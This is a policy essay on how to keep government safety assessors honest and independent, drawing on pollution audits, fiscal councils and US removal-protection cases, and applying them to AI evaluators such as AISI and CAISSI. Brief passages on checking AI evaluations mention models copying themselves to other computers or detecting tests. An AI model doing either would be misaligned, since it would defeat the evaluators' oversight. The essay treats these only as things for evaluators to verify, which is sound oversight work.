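Internal papers are more helpful than counting because they sometimes record why people kept quiet. In 1987 the British agriculture ministry worried about exports, as the dual-mandate theory would predict. But the clearest case of officials avoiding a safety measure to protect a nuclear project comes from Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wasn't part of METI.

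Only the beef and Fukushima cases involved a dual mandate in the strict sense. The Post Office and Australia's welfare agency were defending systems they used themselves. In all four scandals, someone with no duty to promote anything could have raised the alarm, but Britain's chief medical officer repeated the reassurance, Japan's safety commission hesitated, the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, and Australia's Ombudsman relied on the department it was investigating.

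A recent Japanese case shows how a company can deceive an independent regulator. Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake. It told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves and used the one closest to the average. Its staff had actually picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

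Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 but didn't admit a possible problem until January 2026. Its workers had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). The government was speeding up restarts when the findings came out in September (Yamaguchi, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, 2026), but the deception had begun years earlier, and nobody has shown that ministers caused it. The NRA's separation from METI couldn't help it spot false data from a company. To do that, its staff would have needed the calculations for every wave Chubu generated, including those it discarded. An AI evaluator has the same problem if it sees only the test results a developer has selected.

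American aviation doesn't fit the theory neatly either. The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote flying until 1996, and air travel became much safer while that duty was in force. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, happened more than twenty years after Congress removed it. This history doesn't prove that dual mandates are harmless, because better engines and radar would have made flying safer under almost any regulator.

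In all four scandals, the government or agency had also already vouched for the thing in public. Admitting a fault then meant admitting that the earlier statement was wrong, and the longer the admission was delayed, the more past decisions it would call into question. By 2010 a doubt about Horizon threatened years of convictions, and by 2018 a doubt about Robodebt threatened hundreds of thousands of debts. A regulator with no duty to promote can face the same problem if it has given enough assurances of its own.

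A dual mandate probably adds to the danger, because it gives the person in charge a reason to vouch for something early and control over the evidence that might contradict it. So there is still a good case for separating promotion from assessment, whether in Britain's Cabinet Office or in the EU's AI Office. But a separate assessor also needs its own access to the evidence, which Second Sight and the Ombudsman lacked, and protection from the people it might embarrass.

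Governments could also make it easier to change their minds. When ministers announce that an AI assistant is safe enough for a public service, they could publish the evaluators' doubts and say what result would make them withdraw the assistant, such as testers hijacking it in more than a stated share of attempts. If that happened, they could withdraw it as they had promised.

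## Which safeguards have been measured, and how well do they work?

Public inquiries recommend safeguards but can't test them. Economists and political scientists have tested a few, mostly in fields where someone can later check what an assessor reported. The strongest study is an experiment on pollution audits in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered yearly outside audits of factories likely to pollute badly. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

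The court had set rules to keep the auditors honest: they needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. These rules didn't achieve much. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were presumably inventing at least some of their readings. The regulator's staff trusted the reports so little that they reviewed them mostly as a formality.

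Duflo and her colleagues then tried a different system, with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for the new arrangement, which ran for two years from 2009:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
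- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

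Better auditors can't easily explain the difference, because some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. A stricter comparison of the same firms' readings with the back-checks pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the readings). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

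The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest audits led to cleaner water because plant owners expected the regulator to act on them. An honest AI assessment may have less effect in Britain or the US, where evaluators' findings don't oblige anyone to act.

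### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they also thought some would fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing them.

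Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay made reports more accurate, but something else could have changed that January, so the evidence is weaker than the main result. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent surprise back-check, which suggests that checking helps even when the plant still pays the auditor.

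So a government that copied only the cheapest part, such as assigning auditors at random, couldn't count on an 80% improvement. Even the full package left some false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 14% there. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

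This is hard to apply to government evaluators, mainly because the pressure in Gujarat came from the companies. The regulator wanted accurate reports and helped run the experiment. A government that wants a favourable answer can choose which auditors are eligible, set the fee too low or ignore the back-checks. To learn about that kind of pressure, we need cases where the government benefits from inaccurate reports.

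### Governments forecasting their own budgets

A finance ministry has a reason to forecast strong growth, because a rosy forecast makes tax cuts and new spending look affordable. Anyone can check the forecast a few years later. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, did this for 33 countries, most of them European, and found that official forecasts were too optimistic on average:

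| How far ahead | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance forecast too favourable by |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two years | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three years | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

American and British budget forecasts made three years ahead were each too favourable by about 3% of GDP. In 2001 George W. Bush's White House predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size. The bias isn't constant, though. Frankel cites research showing that American officials underestimated revenue between 1993 and 1999, mostly under Bill Clinton.

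Frankel suggests that errors are larger in forecasts that look further ahead because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Some of the errors may be bad luck. Many of the European records ran only from 2001 to 2009, so they ended with a financial crisis that few people had predicted, and even an honest forecaster would have looked too optimistic. Comparing official forecasts with private ones helps separate bias from bad luck, since both faced the same shocks. One study that Frankel cites found that Japan's official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high and significantly less accurate than private ones.

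Rules against large deficits seem to have made official budget forecasts more overoptimistic. Euro members had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. For each 1% that output was above its long-run trend, three-year budget forecasts were more optimistic by about 0.29% of GDP in the full sample and by 0.54% in the countries bound by the euro rule. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries with deficits above 3% kept predicting that they would soon fall below that limit. The Gujarat auditors similarly reported plants' pollution as just under the legal limit. Publishing a pass threshold before testing an AI model stops officials from moving the threshold, but it also means everyone knows which number they need to reach. This safeguard works much better if someone without a stake in the result does the measuring.

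Frankel's favourite remedy comes from Chile, where panels of outside experts have estimated long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export, since 2000. The government has to base its budget target on their figures. Chile's one-year budget forecasts were too pessimistic by 1.4% of GDP on average, so they didn't share the usual optimistic bias. But that average covers 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for less than a third of that time, so Chile's forecasters may already have been cautious before the panels were set up.

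### Do fiscal councils make forecasts more honest?

Many countries now have a fiscal council, a non-partisan public body that makes or checks official forecasts and comments on the government's budget plans. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility and the US Congressional Budget Office are examples. Fiscal councils are probably the closest thing to a large-scale trial of having independent assessors work alongside a government that wants good news.

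*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) studied 27 EU countries and found that budget forecasts, excluding interest payments, were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP where a council existed. This simple comparison could be misleading, because honest governments may be the ones that create councils, and their forecasts could be less optimistic even if the councils had no effect.

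Beetsma and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. In simplified form, they estimated:

forecast error = country's usual error + error common to that year + effect of budget rules + effect of a council + other factors

After this adjustment, councils had no statistically significant effect on optimism about growth. The evidence that they reduced optimism about the budget was weak. It was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and only when the researchers allowed for a two-year delay. Councils seemed to make budget forecasts more accurate. Errors in either direction shrank by about 1% of GDP, or roughly two-thirds of the average error, but this result was also significant only at the 10% level.

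Comparing a country with itself removes lasting differences between honest and dishonest governments, but it doesn't account for a government becoming more honest. A new finance minister who takes over after a debt crisis might set up a council and also tell officials to stop exaggerating. The effect of the minister's instruction would then be attributed to the council. To separate the two effects, Beetsma and colleagues looked for something that influenced the creation of councils but had no other connection with forecasting. They couldn't find anything suitable.

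EU law pushed many governments into creating councils they might not have chosen, which offered another possible way around the problem. If those councils also improved forecasts, honest governments couldn't be the whole explanation. But there were too few councils to compare the imposed ones reliably with the others, or to find out whether legal independence or a protected budget made a council more effective. An article on the economics site VoxEU suggests judging from a council's design whether politicians meant it as a smokescreen, for instance by checking whether it has a broad mandate and can publish its reports freely. That is sensible, but it doesn't measure what the council has actually done.

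A newer study, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), is more favourable. It used forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, and estimated the effect of councils by using the fact that countries introduced them in different years. Councils led to meaningfully smaller errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. This strengthens the case that councils improve accuracy, and the growth result goes further than the earlier European study. But governments chose when to create most of these councils, so the timing wasn't random. Smaller errors also don't necessarily mean less political bias, because a council might improve a forecast just by adding skilled staff.

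Bodies outside a government can also be swayed. *Fiscal forecast errors*, a study of 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007, concluded that international organisations' budget projections weren't free of political distortion. It explains that a government knows things about its finances that outsiders don't. An outside forecaster therefore has reason to stay close to the official figure, even if it is slanted. AI evaluators are in a similar position when a developer knows much more about its model than they do.

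Politicians can also manipulate the question that an independent body is asked. Frankel describes how American politicians gave tax cuts an expiry date that they openly intended to cancel. The Congressional Budget Office had to assume that the cuts would expire, so its forecast showed a smaller loss of revenue and misled the public, even though the office did its work correctly. A minister could similarly ask an AI evaluator to test a chatbot without internet access when the government plans to connect the chatbot to the internet a month later.

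Averages may miss the cases where fiscal councils matter most. Kopits (2024) describes governments in Portugal, Slovakia and the UK that tried to rush a budget through without the council's scrutiny. The councils refused to go along, and all three governments backed down. In Spain, the council gave the 2025 budget forecasts only a qualified endorsement because the government hadn't supplied enough information about its plans. AI evaluators could easily do the same if a developer withheld something important, by naming what was missing and declining to give a full verdict.

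### Do legal protections make regulators independent in practice?

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) tested how closely formal independence correlates with actual independence among 87 regulators in 17 western European countries. The regulators covered seven fields, including medicines, food safety and financial markets.

They scored formal independence from the regulators' legal rules, such as the length of the chief executive's term, the grounds for dismissal and control of the budget. For actual independence, they used the careers of 321 chief executives as a substitute. One measure was how quickly a regulator went through chief executives. The other, "vulnerability", was the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. They rescaled both measures to have the same average and spread, and combined them:

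actual independence = 1 − (turnover + vulnerability) ÷ 2

Once the researchers accounted for differences between countries, regulators with more legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in formal independence raised the score for actual independence by about 0.2, roughly a quarter of the usual spread between regulators. An equivalent increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the UK, raised it by more than twice as much. For Greece's financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have needed to match Norway's rule of law and also give the regulator some of the strongest legal protections in the sample.

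This finding is fragile. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Perhaps countries whose politicians tend to ignore the law write more protections into it. When the researchers counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant. They also combined all legal protections into a single score, so the study can't show whether a fixed term helps more than a separate budget.

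Chief executives' careers are also an imperfect guide to independence. An obedient one may keep the job for years, and an independent one may leave for a better salary. Hanretty and Koop looked at the longest-serving chief executives and found little sign of obedience, but they couldn't rule it out in general. They quote a newspaper's account of the Labour government's decision around 2000 not to reappoint the head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading. Some people said ministers disliked his refusal to open politically motivated inquiries, while others thought he wasn't up to the job, but his departure counts the same way in the statistics in either case.

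CAISSI lost two directors in 2026, so it would score badly on turnover, but that isn't evidence that anyone changed a finding. Hanretty and Koop's results suggest that a law protecting CAISSI's director would probably help somewhat, but less if the White House was willing to get around it.

### Checking an AI assessment

Back-checks look like the most promising of these safeguards for AI, and a government wouldn't need to repeat a whole assessment to use them. Suppose evaluators ran 50 tests on a model and misreported ten of them. A second team that reran ten of the 50, chosen at random, would have about a 92% chance of including at least one misreported test. If the evaluators had misreported only one, the chance would be 20%. Rerunning tests also can't reveal a danger that the first team never looked for.

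The second team would need the same access as the first, but would have to report to a different boss. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could go to the same outlet pipe with the same equipment. For AI, the developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available, with the same safeguards switched off and the same tools and computing power. Unless the model was open-weight, the second team would need a contract or a law that guaranteed its access.

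Paying evaluators when their results match a back-check is riskier for AI than for pollution. Gujarat's auditors didn't know what the colleges rechecking their readings would find, so measuring honestly was the best way to match them. Two AI teams that both expect the minister to want a reassuring answer could each give one, and so match, without testing properly. They should at least record their findings separately before seeing each other's. Planting dangers for them to find, as Houston's crime laboratory did with fake cases, would help show whether they had really looked.

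Other AI findings are forecasts, and evaluators could treat them like budget forecasts. If evaluators predict that downloadable models will match today's best closed model within six months, anyone can check the prediction six months later. Austria's fiscal council does this kind of checking and published an evaluation in November 2024 of forecasts from 2005 to 2023, according to the Council of the European Union. An AI evaluator that published its predictions with probabilities would build a similar record, though the record would take several years to become informative.

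There may never be a useful record for the worst risks. If the true risk of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90%. At 5% a year, it would still be about 60%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

Frankel's results suggest that these are also the judgements pressure will distort most, because officials were most optimistic where uncertainty was greatest. A good record on hacking tests would therefore be only limited evidence that an evaluator was candid about the risk of catastrophe. Evaluators could make the harder judgements easier to examine by listing the testable claims behind them, such as that a model can't copy itself to another computer or can't tell when someone is testing it. A second team could then check those claims, though nobody could check the final probability.

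## Which legal protections hold when a government wants a different answer?

Recent American cases help show which legal protections matter, which Hanretty and Koop's averages don't, because since early 2025 the Trump administration has dismissed or cut back several assessors whom Congress had protected in different ways. These are single cases under one president, so they can show how a protection fails but not how often. The underlying dispute is much older, and the leading court case on dismissals arose because Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, fired an official whom the law was supposed to protect.

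### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Removal protection blocks the most direct form of pressure, the threat of dismissal. President Roosevelt fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without giving any of the causes the law required. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC didn't exercise executive power. Congress relied on that ruling for the next 90 years when it designed agencies.

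In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), striking down the FTC's removal protection and overruling the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf.

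Dozens of agencies have similar protections, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove their members at will. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices thought the agencies at risk included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents.

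The one established exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove a Fed governor while the case continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the two rulings were in "serious tension", Talking Points Memo reported. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), describes the exception as narrow because it rests on a long history of keeping monetary policy independent. AI evaluators have existed only since 2023, so they can't point to a similar history.

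If Congress protected CAISSI's director from dismissal, the government would probably find that law harder to attack than the one protecting FTC commissioners, because CAISSI may not exercise executive power. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises that power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, for instance by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing. He added that some offices may have no such power, and cited an older ruling that had set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". CAISSI tests models that developers volunteer and reports what it finds, but it can't fine or sue anyone.

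The Court also didn't decide whether Congress can still restrict the removal of officials whom a department head appoints, which older rulings allowed. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put those rulings in doubt, so a CAISSI director might lose the job even with legal protection from removal.

In the United States, the president's power to dismiss officials is a further reason to separate the tester from the regulator, as British MPs have proposed for AISI. If evaluators could also block a release, they would be acting against private companies, and the president could almost certainly dismiss their head at will. With a separate regulator, the president can control the decision to allow a model while its testers keep some chance of legal protection.

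*Slaughter* doesn't apply in Britain, where Parliament could protect AISI's directors with an ordinary law. It has done something similar for the Office for Budget Responsibility: the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss its chair. A government with a large majority could repeal such a law, but it would have to do so in public.

### A fixed term without removal protection

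The president has never needed a reason to remove the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures on jobs and prices. Although fixed terms are supposed to discourage a new government from replacing officials just because its predecessor chose them, under the U.S. Code the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed".

On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth for July and sharply reduced its figures for May and June. Trump called the numbers "rigged" and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. According to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), the administration has never presented evidence of rigging.

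The bureau continued to publish bad news. On 7 August 2026, it reported the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's removal, and the Senate confirmed a new commissioner a few hours later. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data in the intervening year and noted that the bureau had reported job losses in some months.

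The fixed term failed to protect the commissioner, but the figures seem to have survived anyway, partly thanks to the Senate. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, and withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy commissioner ran the bureau until the job went to Brett Matsumoto, who had worked there since 2015. The Senate's power to refuse a nominee is one of the checks that *Slaughter* leaves in place, though a president can get round it by using acting heads, as at the FDA.

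The bureau also has protections that CAISSI lacks. Every month it publishes the same set of figures, which a large career staff produces by known methods, so a commissioner would struggle to change a number without anyone noticing. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance. CAISSI has a small staff and publishes a few model assessments a year, each of which requires new decisions about what to test and how, so a compliant director could do much more damage there.

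Even if the data were sound, the dismissal may have been expensive. Bloom and colleagues compared a newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty in the weeks before and after McEntarfer's removal. They converted the increase into roughly $20 billion in lost output, while the bureau's annual budget was $704 million. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, because the weak jobs report came out the same day as the dismissal and could have raised uncertainty by itself, and one of the paper's four writers, Erica Groshen, used to run the bureau. But it's plausible that people trust a number less after the president fires the person responsible for it, whether or not the number is right.

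The bureau's lack of resources is a bigger worry than falsification. It has had too little money under both parties, and at the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were vacant. It has reduced the sample of prices behind its main inflation measure and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. No law about the commissioner's term could have prevented these problems.

### Boards with several members

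A board makes it harder for one appointee to control an agency's findings, and if its members come from both parties, somebody from the opposition will see the evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. They were also nominally protected from removal. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the Democrats, Christopher Hanson, without giving cause. After *Slaughter*, a member in Hanson's position would have little chance of winning in court.

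The month before, Trump had signed Executive Order 14300, which told the commission to rewrite its rules and set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. This brings back some of the dual mandate that Congress tried to end when it created the commission in the 1970s.

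The resulting changes cover 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In July 2026 the commission proposed replacing the requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined thresholds. The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether the commission has considered how so many changes together would affect safety.

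There is a respectable argument for the overhaul. The commission's chair, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy in June 2026 while arguing that rising demand for power requires quicker licensing (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Setting the acceptable dose is also partly a decision about how much risk to take, which an elected president may legitimately influence. None of this is evidence that anyone has altered a technical finding. But members now know that disagreeing with the president could end their careers at the commission, so outsiders have less reason to treat members' agreement as independent support.

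Congress could still require a quorum, so that a board can't act when too many seats are empty, or a supermajority, so that the president's party can't act alone. The Congressional Research Service lists both among the remaining options and warns that they could slow an agency down or stop it. That is a serious drawback for an AI evaluator, because a government that wants fast adoption may be happy with an evaluator that does nothing. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, lost its quorum in January 2017 and couldn't decide those appeals again until March 2022.

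A board that assesses AI should therefore let any single member order a test or publish a dissent. The nuclear commission already has a procedure for staff to record formal objections, and the September letter requested all the objections to the overhaul. Such a record wouldn't protect anyone's job, but it would show Congress where the experts disagreed.

### A founding statute and a line to Congress

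The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is the closest precedent for what reformers want for CAISSI. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The office checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and must produce an unclassified annual report. Two former Pentagon officials called the office an "honest broker" and a "truth-teller", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

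On 27 May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to eliminate functions that were "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory", as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. He kept the office itself, as its founding statute required, but treated work that the law didn't mention as optional.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff said they had received more weapons programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. When the Pentagon stopped a support contract, they also lost access to test data for about two months. A letter to Hegseth from two Democrats, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives more figures from the audit. The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the list of programmes under oversight shrank from 265 to 173. There had been about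 two programmes for each civilian post, and afterwards there were nearly six:

265 ÷ 126 ≈ 2.1 before, and 173 ÷ 30 ≈ 5.8 after

This leaves out military staff, and some of the posts were administrative, so it is only a rough guide to workload.

Hegseth wanted to deliver weapons faster and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year, so he had reasons other than silencing the testers. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it didn't report that anyone had changed a test result. But a tester with three times as many programmes will probably find fewer faults in each.

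The cuts also removed the office's senior civilian deputies. Their rank had put them "on more equal standing" with the military leaders in charge of the weapons, and they had kept the office running smoothly when administrations changed. A law that protected only the director would not have protected these deputies.

Multi-year funding might not have helped either. It protects an evaluator from threats during annual budget negotiations, but these cuts came from inside the department. The funding would have protected the testers only if the law had also forbidden Hegseth to spend it on something else. Congress responded in its defence law for 2026 by requiring the secretary to request a "sufficient" budget for the office. The two Democrats say the department isn't meeting this requirement. A weakness of the law is that the secretary, who made the cuts, also judges what is sufficient. A required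 minimum number of technical staff would be harder to dispute.

The office's direct line to Congress did help bring about the audit. A Senate committee requested it, and 13 months after Hegseth's order the public could read what the order had done. But in August 2026 Senator Warren's office was still asking Hegseth to reverse the cuts. Reporting directly to a legislature lets its members find out about pressure, but they still have to care enough to use their own powers.

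### A duty to publish

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon testing office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports (POGO, 2026). The Pentagon said it removed them to strengthen operational security. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thinks the removal was illegal, because one law requires an unclassified report to Congress and another requires the Pentagon to publish such reports. The August story *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also covers the demands from Congress for an explanation.

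The attempt at secrecy didn't work very well. On 17 August anyone who knew the addresses could still find the reports on the Pentagon's website, and the watchdog group has since linked to them on its own site. A government can much more easily prevent the next report from appearing than withdraw one that thousands of people could already have downloaded, so a legal duty to publish is most useful before a report is released.

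The duty works best with a fixed date. When a 43-day government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting data in October 2025, people were expecting that month's unemployment rate and noticed that it was missing. By contrast, when officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its reports in June 2026, outsiders couldn't tell which reports, if any, they were missing.

Congress could require CAISI to publish its main results within, say, 60 days of finishing a test. The full report, including any details that would help an attacker, could go only to the committees that oversee intelligence. If CAISI had to withhold an entire report for security reasons, it could still announce that the report existed and give its completion date. These rules would block delay and suppression, but a superior could still choose an easy test, so the duty to publish should also cover test plans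 and thresholds.

### Rules that protect staff

The staff who produced a finding are the people most likely to know if somebody changes it. Scientific integrity rules prohibit officials from interfering, and whistleblower laws are supposed to protect staff who report interference. The Commerce Department removed the ban on political interference from its integrity policy after about 19 months. Because a department can rewrite its own rules, CAISI's staff would be safer if Congress put the ban into law.

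Whistleblower rights have a different weakness. They mostly help after the damage is done. Rick Bright's complaint about hydroxychloroquine made his account public, but he had already lost his post. *Slaughter* could weaken these rights further, because the president can now probably dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears retaliation claims. Employees who complain about the administration would then have their cases decided by people it can fire.

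The administration is also reclassifying an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work affects policy, which would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen told Mutikani she feared this would include statisticians, who don't make policy but whose numbers influence it. The same could happen to AI evaluators, whose results can lead to export controls. Job protection for career staff may be the most important protection, because at the Bureau of Labor Statistics they kept producing honest figures after the president fired their boss.

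### Barkow's case for looking beyond dismissal

Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers focus too much on whether a president can fire an agency's head. She worried mainly about capture, in which a rich industry gradually wins over the agency meant to police it. This can happen even when the agency's head is fully protected from being fired. She therefore wanted agency designers to consider other features too, including where the agency's money comes from, what qualifications its leaders need, which jobs they can take afterwards, and whether it can publish information that is politically hard to ignore.

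*Slaughter* makes this advice more useful because most of these measures don't depend on removal protection. The events of 2025 and 2026 support part of the advice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did better than the law governing it would suggest because of who worked there and how it published. But the Pentagon's testing office had politically powerful information and reported directly to Congress, and it still lost three-quarters of its civilian posts. Barkow was right that removal protection isn't enough, but no set of design features will protect an agency for long if the president's party in Congress doesn't enforce them.

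Her concern about industry also applies to AI. A rule against joining a developer for a year or two after leaving CAISSI would reduce the temptation for staff to please a future employer. But it would make the centre's jobs less attractive to people who can earn far more elsewhere, so the government would probably have to pay them better.

### The bills before Congress

CAISSI has none of these statutory protections, because Congress has never written the centre's duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do that. According to Transformer, the House Science Committee considered the bill in the last week of June 2026. The bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the ceiling set by House budget rules, and commission a study on moving the centre out of NIST.

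Transformer argues that this would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. That is true, but a statute does not always prevent cuts. The Pentagon's testing office had statutory authority for 42 years before Hegseth cut it back. Listing the centre's duties in law may even limit its work, if a future secretary treats everything else as "non-statutory". The bill would be much stronger if it set a minimum number of technical staff and deadlines for publication.

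The Great American AI Act, drafted by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The centre would also license the private organisations that audit AI models. That could weaken the director's claim to removal protection, because issuing and withdrawing licences looks much more like executive power than running tests does. The bill had still not been introduced in July. A clause overriding state AI laws had left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

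Three later proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would go further. Transformer's December survey, *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The president could almost certainly dismiss the regulator's head at will, and the regulator would sit inside the department that promotes American AI abroad. If one of these bills advances, its sponsors should keep the testers separate from the regulator and give them their own right to publish.

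Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a law that reduced presidential control over agencies, and the next Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. The best chance may be to attach the protections to a bill the president wants, such as the annual defence bill.

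### What evaluators lose by being insulated

An evaluator with strong legal protection is of little use if nobody consults it, and there is some evidence that closeness to ministers helps. AISI has no statutory basis, yet Transformer reports that it has more influence across government than CAISI and that it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its interim director in 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI.

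AISI also has more than three times as many staff, so its size could explain much of this. But ministers may have given it the money because they knew and trusted the people running it. An evaluator outside government might have to wait longer for classified information about weapons, and a developer would have less reason to fear offending it.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. Energy, for example, has supercomputers and nuclear secrets. But another department would have its own interests. The Department of War buys AI, so evaluators there would be judging their employer's purchases, as its weapons testers do.

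However, assessors can have access and still keep some independence. For about four decades, the weapons testers worked inside the Pentagon with access to its secrets, while the law let them report separately to Congress. That arrangement eventually proved vulnerable, but both the Pentagon's critics and its former procurement chiefs seem to have valued it.

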